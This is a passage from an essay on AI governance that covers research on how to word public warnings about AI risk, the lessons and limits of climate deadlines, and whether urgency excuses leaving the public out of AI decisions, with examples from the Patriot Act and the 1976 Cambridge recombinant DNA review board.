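Other research suggests that campaigners may do better by emphasising nearer and more ordinary harms than extinction. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the threat with their own lives. In the Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, environmental harms from AI scored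 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from AI's present harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people who read about existential risks from AI remained just as concerned about those harms.

The climate research applies only partly to AI. People had heard about climate change for decades before these experiments, and most participants in the 63-country study already believed in it, so one more message could hardly change their minds. Opinions about AI may be less settled. But climate deadlines are based on measurements of temperature and emissions, while AI deadlines are often based on the judgement of people with access to unpublished results. The public may therefore find AI deadlines less credible,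 as the response to the 2060 date suggests. AI deadlines are also much shorter, so people will still remember a warning about early 2027 when the date arrives, whereas many had forgotten the 2018 headlines well before 2030.

### Who decides when time is short?

A shortage of time is a convenient excuse for leaving the public out of decisions about AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI in a direction that benefits society. Landemore points out that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. She makes a similar complaint about two scenarios, neither of which addresses what people want from AI. In her reading, *AI 2027* treats the public as people for experts to protect, and *Europe 2031* treats them at best as an audience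 to mobilise behind a plan that officials and executives have already made.

Her complaint is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, which describes what its writers feared would happen, including a few people making decisions in private. It applies better to documents that recommend a plan, such as the July statement.

Emergency measures can also outlast the emergency. Asayama and colleagues warn that politicians could use the language of a climate emergency to justify more authoritarian government. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An AI law with an expiry date could become permanent too, particularly if it gave officials powers they came to rely on.

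But delay also leaves the public out of the decision. Landemore says "a handful of frontier AI companies and a couple of governments" are now deciding for everyone else. While legislators wait for better evidence, those companies keep choosing what to build and release, and their choices can become hard to change. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, gives the example of early social media platforms, which set norms for privacy and data sharing that persist even though people now recognise the harm. Another of its examples, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker because economists dispute whether the alternatives were much better.

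Landemore's proposal shows how hard the problem is to avoid. To save time, she wants to start with a consultation through the companies' chatbots, which would give those companies the first draft of the rules that govern them.

A public body can sometimes move quickly without relying on the industry. The scientists at Asilomar had settled their precautions largely among themselves. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a temporary halt to them and appointed a review board of residents, most of whom had no scientific training. The board questioned scientists on both sides and recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council made those safeguards law in February 1977, about seven months after calling for the halt.
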